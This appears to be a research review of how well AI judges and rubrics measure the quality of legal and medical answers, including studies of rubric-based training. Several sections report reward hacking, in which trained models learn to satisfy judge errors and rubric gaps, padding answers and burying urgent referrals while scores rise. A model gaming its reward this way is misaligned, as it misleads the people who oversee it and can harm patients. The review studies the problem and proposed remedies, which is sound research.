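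The exam answers were also easier to tell apart. The public-law grades ran from 1 to 15 out of 18, whereas the four clinical systems were all strong. The law studies mostly compared marks on single answers, while Feng and colleagues compared rankings of four systems.

Agreement in law may also have been higher because the human graders used the same material as the judge. The public-law examiner graded with his own solution and points scheme, and the reviewers in *BenGER* used the judge's rubric. The good results from law exams therefore apply best to test sets for which an expert has already written a solution. A law firm checking the advice its AI system has just given a client has no such solution, so its situation is closer to that of the clinical judges.

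### Self-preference, length and citations

Judges sometimes favour answers from their own model or company. In the missing-information study, GPT-5.5 accepted 86% of its own answers, while the other three judges accepted an average of 70% of them. Part of this gap of 16 percentage points arises because GPT-5.5 was also lenient with other systems' answers. Subtracting that general leniency leaves 11 points. The same calculation gives 11 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 4 for Grok 4.3 and −2 for Claude Opus 4.8.

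The estimate of self-preference for GPT-5.5 alone is too uncertain to rule out zero, but the effect across all four models is statistically significant (p = 0.04). It was large enough to change GPT-5.5's ranking. The model ranked second when it was the only judge, with overconfident answers to 14% of the incomplete questions, but close to last when the other three judges graded it, with 30%. Feng and colleagues also found a strong self-preference in GPT-5.5, mainly on accuracy and clinical utility. An evaluator can avoid most of the problem by choosing a judge from another company, although models from different companies may still share some blind spots because their training data is similar.

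Length is harder to separate from quality because a longer answer may be more complete. OpenAI adjusts HealthBench's rubric scores by about three points per 500 characters, but an overall judge has no fixed criteria to limit the effect of length. Only one of the 49 studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed tested whether its judge preferred longer answers.

Physicians' ratings also varied with answer length. When Gemini's answer was the longer of the two, physicians rated it more accurate than the alternative 6 percentage points more often than they rated it less accurate. When it was the shorter, they rated it less accurate 25 points more often than more accurate. GPT-5.5's answers were the shorter in 83% of its comparisons, so some of the disagreement over its rank may come from the physicians' preference for longer answers, though they may also have noticed real omissions.

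Citations can sway a judge that does not check them. In Rakhmasari and colleagues' study, the answers that the judges preferred had three times as many citations, but they were also longer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of citations from that of length.

Physicians may respond to citations in a similar way. Feng and colleagues randomly assigned about a third of their physicians to see the answers with citations. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 36 percentage points in that group and 25 among those who saw only the text. The difference may be due to chance, and a visible source is a legitimate reason to trust a statement. But the citations may also have made the same text look more accurate or revealed which system had written it.

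Judges' sensitivity to the order and format of answers seems to have shrunk the most. Li, Akhtar and colleagues conclude that larger and newer models judge more consistently when an evaluator swaps two answers or changes the scoring scale, but this rests on general tests, and only three of their 49 studies checked the effect of order. Self-preference persists but now seems to vary more between models, from undetectable in Claude Opus 4.8 to substantial in GPT-5.5. There is too little evidence to tell whether length and citations now influence judges less.

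Leniency shows no clear trend across GPT versions. GPT-4o was the most generous of the four judges that Fan and colleagues compared, GPT-5.1 was much stricter than the physicians in Zheng and colleagues' study, and GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge of the incomplete questions. A newer model is not always a better judge, either. Given the model solution and the points scheme, GPT-5 reached a kappa of 0.91 on the public-law answers, while its successor GPT-5.1 reached 0.36.

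## What happens when systems are chosen or trained by the proxy

Most of the evidence so far comes from cases where developers did not use the proxy to pick answers or train models. When they do, part of any rise in proxy scores comes from answers that the proxy overrates.

### Picking the best of many answers

Suppose a system writes 100 answers to the trailer question and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If proxy scores and quality are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and they rise together along a straight line) with correlation r, then:

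expected quality = r × proxy score

When a proxy is used to pick the best of 100 answers, the chosen answer scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average on that proxy. Its expected quality is about 2.0 standard deviations above the average if the proxy's correlation with expert grades is 0.78, as it is for DeCE, and 0.9 if the correlation is 0.35, which Yu and colleagues found for a single mark from a language model.

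| Answers to choose from | Proxy score of the best | Expected quality if r = 0.78 | If r = 0.69 | If r = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

In the healthcare studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, the median correlation between model judges and experts was 0.69. The lowest correlations came mostly from open-ended counselling and from clinical texts graded on several qualities at once.

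In this model, choosing the answer with the highest proxy score improves expected quality whenever r is above zero, but by less than the score rises. At r = 0.35, choosing from 1,000 answers instead of 10 raises the winning score by 1.7 and expected quality by only 0.6. The best-scoring of 100 answers would still be worse than the average answer about 18% of the time at r = 0.35, compared with less than 1% at r = 0.78.

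Published correlations probably overstate r for a developer who is choosing among 100 answers from one system to one question. The 0.78 comes from five systems and 20 questions, so it partly reflects differences between strong and weak systems and between easy and hard questions, which don't help with that choice. Developers still rely on such figures. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training large models, cites the 0.78 to support using DeCE for its legal evaluation.

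### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control, an observation now called Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind it, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The shortfall in the table is regressional. When the correlation is imperfect, some of the top scorer's score is due to luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, calls this the easiest kind of shortfall to deal with, because a developer who knows the correlation, r, can discount the score.

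Extremal failure is harder to foresee. Strong selection favors unusual answers, and the proxy may behave differently on those than on the ordinary answers used to validate it. Suppose the proxy correlates with quality at r = 0.78 for 99% of answers, but one answer in 100 has a flaw that the proxy rewards. Flawed answers are 2 standard deviations below average in quality but 5 above average in proxy score. The correlation across all answers is still about 0.60. Choosing the highest-scoring of 10 answers gives an expected quality of 0.9 standard deviations above average, but choosing from 100 gives about 0.6 below, which is worse than picking at random. This happens because a set of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one flawed answer, which nearly always gets the highest proxy score.

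In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that extreme optimisation of a proxy can be useless or harmful, depending on the tail of the proxy's errors, meaning how often very large errors occur. A validation test on 100 ordinary answers gives very little information about that tail.

Causal failure happens when the proxy correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, but selecting for length yields longer answers that are no better.

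Medicine has long had this problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements such as blood pressure or tumour size that researchers use in place of outcomes such as survival. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed those beats. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two such drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had been shown to suppress. Patients taking the drugs were more than twice as likely to die as those taking the placebo. The irregular beats were a sign of heart damage, but suppressing them did not repair the damage, and the drugs had dangers of their own.

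A surrogate can therefore predict outcomes well in untreated patients but still be a poor guide to treatment. To validate one, researchers need trials showing that treatments which change the marker also change the outcome. To validate an AI proxy in the same way, they would deliberately raise the score and have experts check whether the answers improved. The German exam study took the first of these steps by supplying the model solution's provisions, which raised citation overlap far more than essay scores.

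In adversarial failure, a person or system tries to manipulate the proxy. For example, a vendor who knows that a test rewards citations can add more of them. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the models of 2022 were too weak to do this themselves, but later ones might. Training can produce similar behaviour without any such intent, because it makes high-scoring text more common.

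### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This resembles picking the best of several answers thousands of times, except that each round changes the answers the model writes in the next.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested what happens when a model is trained on a judge's rubric-based scores in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, 19,800 science questions. They distinguish two sources of failure. The judge may credit an answer with meeting criteria it does not meet, or the rubric may omit something important, so that even accurate grading favours worse answers.

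To study the first, they ran the same training with two judges, a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the results but was not used in training. Before training, the weak judge matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and the strong judge on 92%.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the last check and calculated:

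exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the apparent new progress was false. That share may have risen without the model getting better at fooling the judge. If real improvements run out while the judge keeps making mistakes at the same rate, mistakes make up a growing share of the new credits. Either way, further training achieved little. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% at step 200, then slipped to 27.7%. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and roughly stayed there.

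An ordinary validation test would have given little warning of this difference. Against about 3,200 medical verdicts by human experts, the weak judge had a macro-F1 of 0.76 and the strong one 0.80. Both scores would look acceptable, and the gap seems minor. But the cases where the weak judge was wrong came up repeatedly during training.

The judge made three kinds of mistakes. It accepted part of a criterion as the whole (36%), assumed something that the answer only implied (35%), or accepted a related statement in place of the required one (29%). For the trailer question, it might give full credit for "identifies the finance lease and explains the warranty" to an answer that only identifies the lease. Bundled criteria like this are a bigger problem in training than in a one-off test, because the model can learn to write just the easy half. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes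 in similar proportions, but about a seventh as many.

Larger models did not solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel scored the answers higher, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

### When accurate grading still favours worse answers

To study the second source of failure, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with the original model's. Judges from a three-model panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

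The judges without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows how the average ratings on the study's own test questions and on HealthBench changed with training.

| Quality | Change on the study's questions | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
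| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The rubrics help explain the pattern. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. It is much harder to list everything an answer might get wrong than to list what a good one should mention. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. In HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, 22.5% of the weight was for avoiding faults, which may be one reason the damage was smaller there.

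The two percentages make the comparison look slightly worse than it is. The judges without rubrics still had detailed instructions to penalise padding and count false claims. Longer answers contain more claims, so they tend to contain more false ones even if the share of false claims stays the same. In this study, that share was almost unrelated to how many of the content criteria an answer met. The fall in factual correctness may therefore come mostly from length, though a patient could still act on any of the false claims.

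### Higher coverage, lower appropriateness

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) found a larger reversal and offered a different explanation. It trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on medical rubrics and then measured the coverage and appropriateness of its answers. Coverage is the score on the rubrics that HealthBench's physicians wrote for each case. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that HealthBench reuses across many cases, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. These criteria were not used in training.

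Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. An evaluator who looked only at coverage would have reported an improvement. The trained model wrote about four times as much as the original. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

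The study attributes the problem to the way the reward adds up the criteria. Each criterion adds a fixed amount, however hard it is to meet. Suppose a rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria, including one for deciding correctly whether the patient needs emergency care and one for a reminder to drink fluids. Training that raised the model's chance of making the right decision from 40% to 60% would raise the expected score by 0.2/30. Training it to include the reminder in every answer, instead of one in ten, would raise the score by 0.9/30 and require no medical reasoning.

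The researchers tested this incentive before training any model. They edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how much each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100. The table compares the ordinary sum with two alternatives. One groups the same criteria and awards a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. The other, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points.

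| Edit | Sum | Grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

With the sum as the reward, an answer that drops its most important advice but names one more relevant item, without discussing it, scores about six points higher. ProRubric reduces that gain to roughly zero, which is an improvement but does little to discourage the change. Removing the key advice doesn't lower the score much under any of the three rewards.

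Grouping changes the incentive because meeting a criterion earns points only if the answer also meets the rest of its group. Suppose there are four criteria worth one point each. If they are scored separately, learning to meet one of them reliably adds up to one point to the expected score. If they are scored as a group, it adds up to four points multiplied by the chance that the answer meets the other three. Assuming the criteria are independent, that gain is about 2.9 points when the chance of meeting each of the other three is 90%, but only 0.1 when it is 30%. The model therefore gains more by finishing a nearly complete part of the answer than by meeting easy criteria in many different parts.

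### How much of the loss grouping recovered

The study then trained models with each reward, three times per reward.

| Reward in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Sum, with critical criteria worth three times as much | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
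| Same criteria, with one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Sum, plus a criterion on appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric, plus the same criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Grouping the criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and ProRubric recovered 38%. Asking the judge to read the whole checklist and give one mark did as well as ProRubric, so the benefit seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately. ProRubric's extra complexity adds little in medicine but helped more in science, where the simpler methods recovered much less.

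*DEER* (2025), a test of AI systems that write expert reports, gives a separate reason to be wary of long checklists. Model judges' marks correlated less with human experts' marks when the researchers split broad qualities into many small items. The correlation was highest when the judges also had experts' guidance on the particular task.

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but recovered almost none of the loss, so a length penalty like the one OpenAI applies to HealthBench scores might not have prevented it. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters and were still more appropriate than the shortened ones. But the study's conclusion that length is not the cause is a little too strong, because the shortened answers still averaged 6,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the original model's.

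Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to how the reward adds up the criteria. The table supports both explanations. Adding one criterion, that the answer stick to the question and suit the person asking, recovered nearly as much as grouping did. Doing both recovered about 60% of the loss. But the added criterion is close to what the appropriateness score measures, so it may have taught the model to do well on that test in particular.

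The size of the measured loss depends on the judge. Appropriateness fell by 28 points when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the figures above, but by only 8 when scored by a model from the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna also compared the answers without a rubric. Both preferred the original model to the one trained on the sum, but they disagreed about ProRubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro mostly preferred ProRubric's answers to the original's, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the original's in 80% of the pairs it decided.

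The decline also came early. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 training steps, so a developer who tests the model on something new only at the end will discover the decline too late.

Milder use of the same rubrics did not cause this harm. When the researchers trained the model to imitate published answers, each chosen as the best of six by rubric score, appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage to 35.1. This fits the selection arithmetic, since the best of a handful of answers is rarely an extreme one. But the imitated answers may have been better to start with. The training also lowered scores on a medical exam by almost six points.

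### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy for misapplied criteria is a stronger judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, using one roughly halved the fall in overall quality. A stronger judge is expensive to run, however, because it has to grade every answer the model writes during training.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy that needs no extra resources. At each training step, the reward ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria, so no single shortcut reliably earns reward. All answers to the same question are graded on the same reduced rubric, which keeps the comparison between them fair. Because rubrics often contain similar criteria, the researchers also tried dropping those together. At a 50% dropout rate, two duplicate criteria are both dropped 25% of the time if they are dropped separately, and 50% of the time if they are dropped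 as a block.

GPT-4o-mini judged answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, checked progress on questions from other test sets. The table shows the scores Claude gave an 8-billion-parameter model, both at their peak and averaged over the last third of training.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: peak | Late average | Science: peak | Late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
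| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. In science, stopping ordinary training at its peak would give a much better model than continuing to train with dropout. The medical gains may also be mostly chance, since nearly every result comes from one training run. The researchers repeated only one dropout run, on a medical model half the size, and the late averages were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. Dropping similar criteria together gave higher scores than dropping them separately in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points.

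Changing the weights of the criteria seems less promising. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones produced a worse medical model than ordinary training did, and tripling the weight of critical criteria did not help in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

Another approach is to repair the rubric before training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, have one language model write an answer that meets every criterion but is seriously flawed. If a second model confirms the flaw, a third revises the rubric so that the answer loses points. This repeats for up to seven rounds. One rubric's only criterion was that the answer name Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks until the repair.

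The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. Models trained on the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The tests used general questions rather than professional ones. A model without legal knowledge cannot confirm a legal flaw, but in law or medicine an expert could attack the rubrics instead. A lawyer could quickly write an answer to the trailer question that makes many of the required points and still tells the company to stop paying.

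Held-out criteria, which experts write and developers keep out of training, reveal when the reward has stopped working, though they don't improve it. Both the coverage score and the training judge's score kept looking good while appropriateness collapsed. The held-out criteria need to cover different qualities from the training rubric, since more criteria of the same kind would have the same gaps. They also become less reliable with repeated use. A developer who uses held-out scores to choose the best of 20 versions is selecting on those scores too, and needs new criteria for an unbiased final result.

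Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper warning sign that needs no outside judge. It compares how the model answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. The original model already earned about 75% of the points when it could read the rubric, while no version trained with the weak judge got above 38% without it. The signal measures how far the model has closed that gap, and in every main run it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. Developers can use it to see when the model has stopped learning the rubric, but not to detect when the rubric itself is steering the model toward worse answers.

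### Tests with human experts

The training experiments above used open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, and none trained on legal questions. The researchers also measured the damage with stronger model judges instead of clinicians, which is a reasonable but imperfect substitute. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel members had macro-F1 scores of about 0.80 against human experts, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 on the appropriateness criteria, slightly below the average physician's 0.65.

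*An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) checked a training reward against clinicians' preferences on 521 pairs of answers. Where both the reward model and the clinicians had a preference, they agreed on all 152 pairs for clarity and concision and on 70 of 72 for organisation. For accuracy and completeness, they agreed on only 147 of 205 (72%), compared with the 50% expected by chance. Training on such a reward will probably improve clarity and organisation more reliably than accuracy and completeness.

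Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues at Google (2026) had clinicians judge the trained system itself, with a much more encouraging result. In *ResidencyRL*, they trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on simulated consultations in which a second model played the patient, sometimes an uncooperative one. A model judge scored each consultation on a rubric covering diagnosis, treatment, communication and other qualities, with penalties for safety failures. Board-certified clinicians then compared the trained and original versions on 97 cases, without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained version in 87.6% of them.

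Rubric training can therefore produce a system that clinicians prefer. Several differences from the less successful experiments could explain this result. Gemini was a far stronger model before training. The judge had the details of each simulated case, so it could compare the diagnosis with a known answer, and the reward included penalties for missing danger signs. Asking more questions is also often right in a consultation, whereas extra material in a single written answer can make the advice hard to find. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, and Google both built and tested the system.

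The clinicians' preference was strongest on how completely the system gathered information (90.7%), the kind of quality that is easiest to reward with a rubric. It was weaker on whether the treatment plan was appropriate (75.3%).

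## How a proxy that was once valid stops being so

A proxy can lose validity even if nobody uses it to train systems or select answers. Its correlation with expert grades was measured on particular systems, questions and graders, and any of these can change.

### Closer competitors

Suppose a system's proxy score is its true quality plus an error unrelated to quality. Then:

correlation = SD of quality / √(SD of quality² + SD of error²)

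An evaluator tests the proxy on systems whose quality has a standard deviation (SD) of 10 points and finds a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and quality, which implies an error SD of about 4.8. Later the weak systems drop out, and the remaining systems have a quality SD of 3. The proxy is as accurate as before, but its correlation with quality falls to 3 / √(9 + 23.5) = 0.53. The last column of the table assumes that quality and error both follow a bell curve.

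| SD of quality | Correlation | Pairs of systems in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.72 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.53 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 44% |

Adding questions reduces only the error that comes from having too few of them. If the judge scores one system higher for its style, it will do so on every question.

Leaderboard comparisons tend to fall in the lower rows, because few people enter or buy a system that is clearly worse than the rest. On a competitive test, three points often separate first place from fifth, according to *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026). With the error in this example, a system that is truly three points better than a rival would score lower about a third of the time.

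The review *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) describes studies in which metrics identified poor systems fairly well but agreed less with people about the best systems or systems of similar quality. In *Verify with Caution* (2025), two automatic fact-checkers got 20% and 26% of comparisons between systems wrong on average. Human grades could not separate most of the pairs either.

*DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a method for grading AI-written reports, seems to contradict this. When its developers cut 59 systems to the 12 that the competing teams had marked as their priority, most versions of the method agreed more closely with human rankings. They suspect that teams had entered several nearly identical systems, which filled the longer list with near-ties. If so, the result fits the formula, which depends on how much the systems differ in quality, not on their number. Either way, a correlation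 measured on last year's systems is weak evidence of how well a metric will rank this year's finalists.

### Systems that outdo the experts

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026), sixteen American law professors wrote 40 questions of the kind contract-law students ask. The professors answered the questions, then compared answers without knowing who or what had written them. In 2,918 comparisons between a colleague's answer and an AI system's, they preferred the AI answer 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers.

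Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* reports that the researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, so length probably doesn't explain the result. The best professor did about as well as the AI systems. ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds* reports that these systems included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken that model.

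HealthBench recorded a similar change in medicine. The Decoder reports that in September 2024, physicians could improve AI answers by editing them. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians, who could no longer improve on those models' answers. The comparison is weakened because GPT-4.1 was also the grader and the score counts only improvements that a rubric lists.

A proxy that scores answers by their similarity to a reference answer can rank systems wrongly once they surpass the reference. Suppose a professor's reference answer has a quality of 70, and a proxy gives each answer 100 minus the distance between its quality and 70. Systems of quality 40 and 60 score 70 and 90, which is the right order. Systems of quality 75 and 90 score 95 and 80, so the better system scores lower. Real metrics measure resemblance rather than distance in quality, but they reverse the order in the same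 way whenever the better answer resembles the reference less.

Rubrics should stay valid longer, because an expert can list more points than they would have fitted into one answer, and recognising a good point is easier than thinking of it while writing. But once most systems meet most of the criteria, their scores become too similar to distinguish them well.

Neither study shows that the AI answers are free of error. The professors were only comparing answers, they still preferred a colleague's answer a quarter of the time, and they could not penalise a mistake they didn't notice. A high rubric score doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted a single error, of one of 13 kinds, into each of a set of answers by o3, then graded both versions with the original rubrics from HealthBench and two other medical tests. The scores often didn't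 change, in one case even when the altered answer gave a hundred times the right dose. Two clinical reviewers assessed each of 117 altered answers, and in 80% of these reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

Rubrics caught errors best when a criterion checked the specific fact that was wrong. In a separate test with pairs of true and false answers, removing such criteria raised the share of the hardest pairs that tied from under 4% to 39%. A rubric will therefore probably catch fewer errors as newer systems make different ones.

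### Law and guidelines that have changed

In 2014 Thailand's Supreme Court rejected a woman's claim to her late sister's old-age payment because the Social Security Act did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A reference answer taken from that judgment is now wrong for anyone who asks the same question, although it still describes the law as it stood in 2014.

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) measured how common such changes are. Of 156,650 decisions by four Thai courts, 50.7% cite at least one provision that the legislature has since amended or repealed. The paper also examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found none that grades whether an answer relies on the right version of the law. In the same researchers' earlier benchmark, 2.3% of the citations went out of date within two years.

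The 50.7% overstates the number of wrong references, because many amendments change only the wording. To measure the effect on answers, Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 models the provisions that each court had applied, either as they stood on the day of the decision or as they stand now. The current text lowered scores by 0.45 points out of 10 on the 428 cases where an amendment had changed the rule, but did not lower them on the 331 where it had changed only the wording. Citation overlap hardly fell, because an amended section usually keeps its number.

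Case law changes too, as when *Chevron* was overruled. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites a figure that higher courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions, and describes automatically detecting overturned cases as an unsolved problem.

A medical test can go out of date much faster for one disease than for another. For *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026), experts compared MedGUIDE, a 2025 test of cancer treatment decisions, with the latest American guidelines. They found that 92.2% of the liver cancer questions still matched the guidelines, but only 43.8% did for the most common type of lung cancer, whose guideline goes through four to six versions a year.

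The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on current guidelines. The table shows its accuracy before and after training, including on SEER-Bench, their own cancer-staging test, which follows current standards.

| Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MedGUIDE, liver (mostly current answers) | 63.1% | 82.1% |
| MedGUIDE, lung (mostly outdated answers) | 32.7% | 23.2% |
| SEER-Bench, lung (current answers) | 44.8% | 58.4% |

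Learning current medicine lowered a model's score on the outdated questions. General knowledge tests have the same fault. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that 24% to 64% of their time-sensitive answers were out of date by July 2025, and that newer models lost more points as a result.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 82% and 85% on the MedGUIDE lung questions, so their answers must have matched many of the outdated ones. The models may have learned the old guidelines, or the answer options may not have included anything more current. The questions may also have been in the models' training data.

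### Leaked questions

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in training data. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that trains open medical models, searched 600,361 training examples for text from its test questions and removed 4,197, of which 2,892 matched a single set of exam questions, MedMCQA. This text matching would probably miss a translated question.

Comparing the proxy with experts on the same questions will not reveal a leak, because experts will also rightly give a high rating to a good answer that the system has memorised. The score is accurate for that answer but is little evidence of how the system will handle a question it has never seen, which can only be tested with new questions.

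*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from four online medical communities where verified physicians reply. It had 2,756 cases at publication. Of 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases posted after their training data ended than on the whole set, and the largest drop was 4.0 points.

Yan and colleagues attribute the declines to a combination of leaked cases and outdated knowledge, but newer cases may also be harder. To learn more, they let six models look up medical information while answering cases from January 2026.

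| Model | All cases | January 2026 cases | January 2026 cases, with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2 | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5 | 16.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.5 | 8.7 | 15.5 |

The two weaker models recovered when they could look things up. Looking things up can't restore a memorised answer, so this suggests that they mostly lacked knowledge. But the models didn't get this help with older cases, where it might have raised scores just as much.

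Fresh questions also need fresh grading material, which LiveMedBench produces cheaply by using a small language model to turn each physician's reply into a rubric. Two physicians accepted 91% and 96% of 292 sampled criteria, but on 50 cases the resulting scores correlated at only 0.54 with physicians' scores. The test resists leaks but loses some precision. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is updated less often, twice a year, from published case reports, and involved 239 physicians. Akarajaradwong and colleagues instead keep 500 of their cases secret, which protects the questions but prevents outsiders from checking them for errors.

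### A new judge

Scores from different grader models are not comparable, even with the same rubric. *MeditronFO* graded gpt-oss-120b's HealthBench answers with two graders and compared the results with the scores OpenAI had published for that model.

| Grader | All conversations | Hard conversations | Reused criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's figures) | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
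| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

OpenAI graded a separate set of answers, but the graders in the two lower rows scored the same answers and still differed by 9.4 points overall. Subtracting a constant would not fix this, since Gemma was more generous than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for one conversation and stricter on the reused ones. Gemma had also passed the usual check on the reused criteria, with a macro-F1 of 0.698 against physicians, compared with 0.672 for physicians themselves. That check could not have revealed its generosity on the criteria written for one conversation.

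A lenient grader can also shrink the differences between systems. In *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), two Qwen models scored 7.0 and 13.1 on HealthBench under GPT-4.1, and 24.4 and 27.9 under a more lenient grader, which narrowed the gap from 6.1 points to 3.5. Rankings usually change less than scores. *MedPsy* (2026) found the same order for its own models under three graders. But in Dixit and Hosseini's comparison of six systems on HealthBench Professional, GLM-5.2 scored 1.9 points above Qwen3.8 27B under one grader and 0.6 below it under the other.

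Updating the same judge can have similar effects. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared older and newer versions of models that graded Brazilian school essays out of 1,000. All five version changes made the grading stricter or more lenient, by up to 133 points. A school that updated its judge between two year groups could mistake a shift that large for a change in its students' writing.

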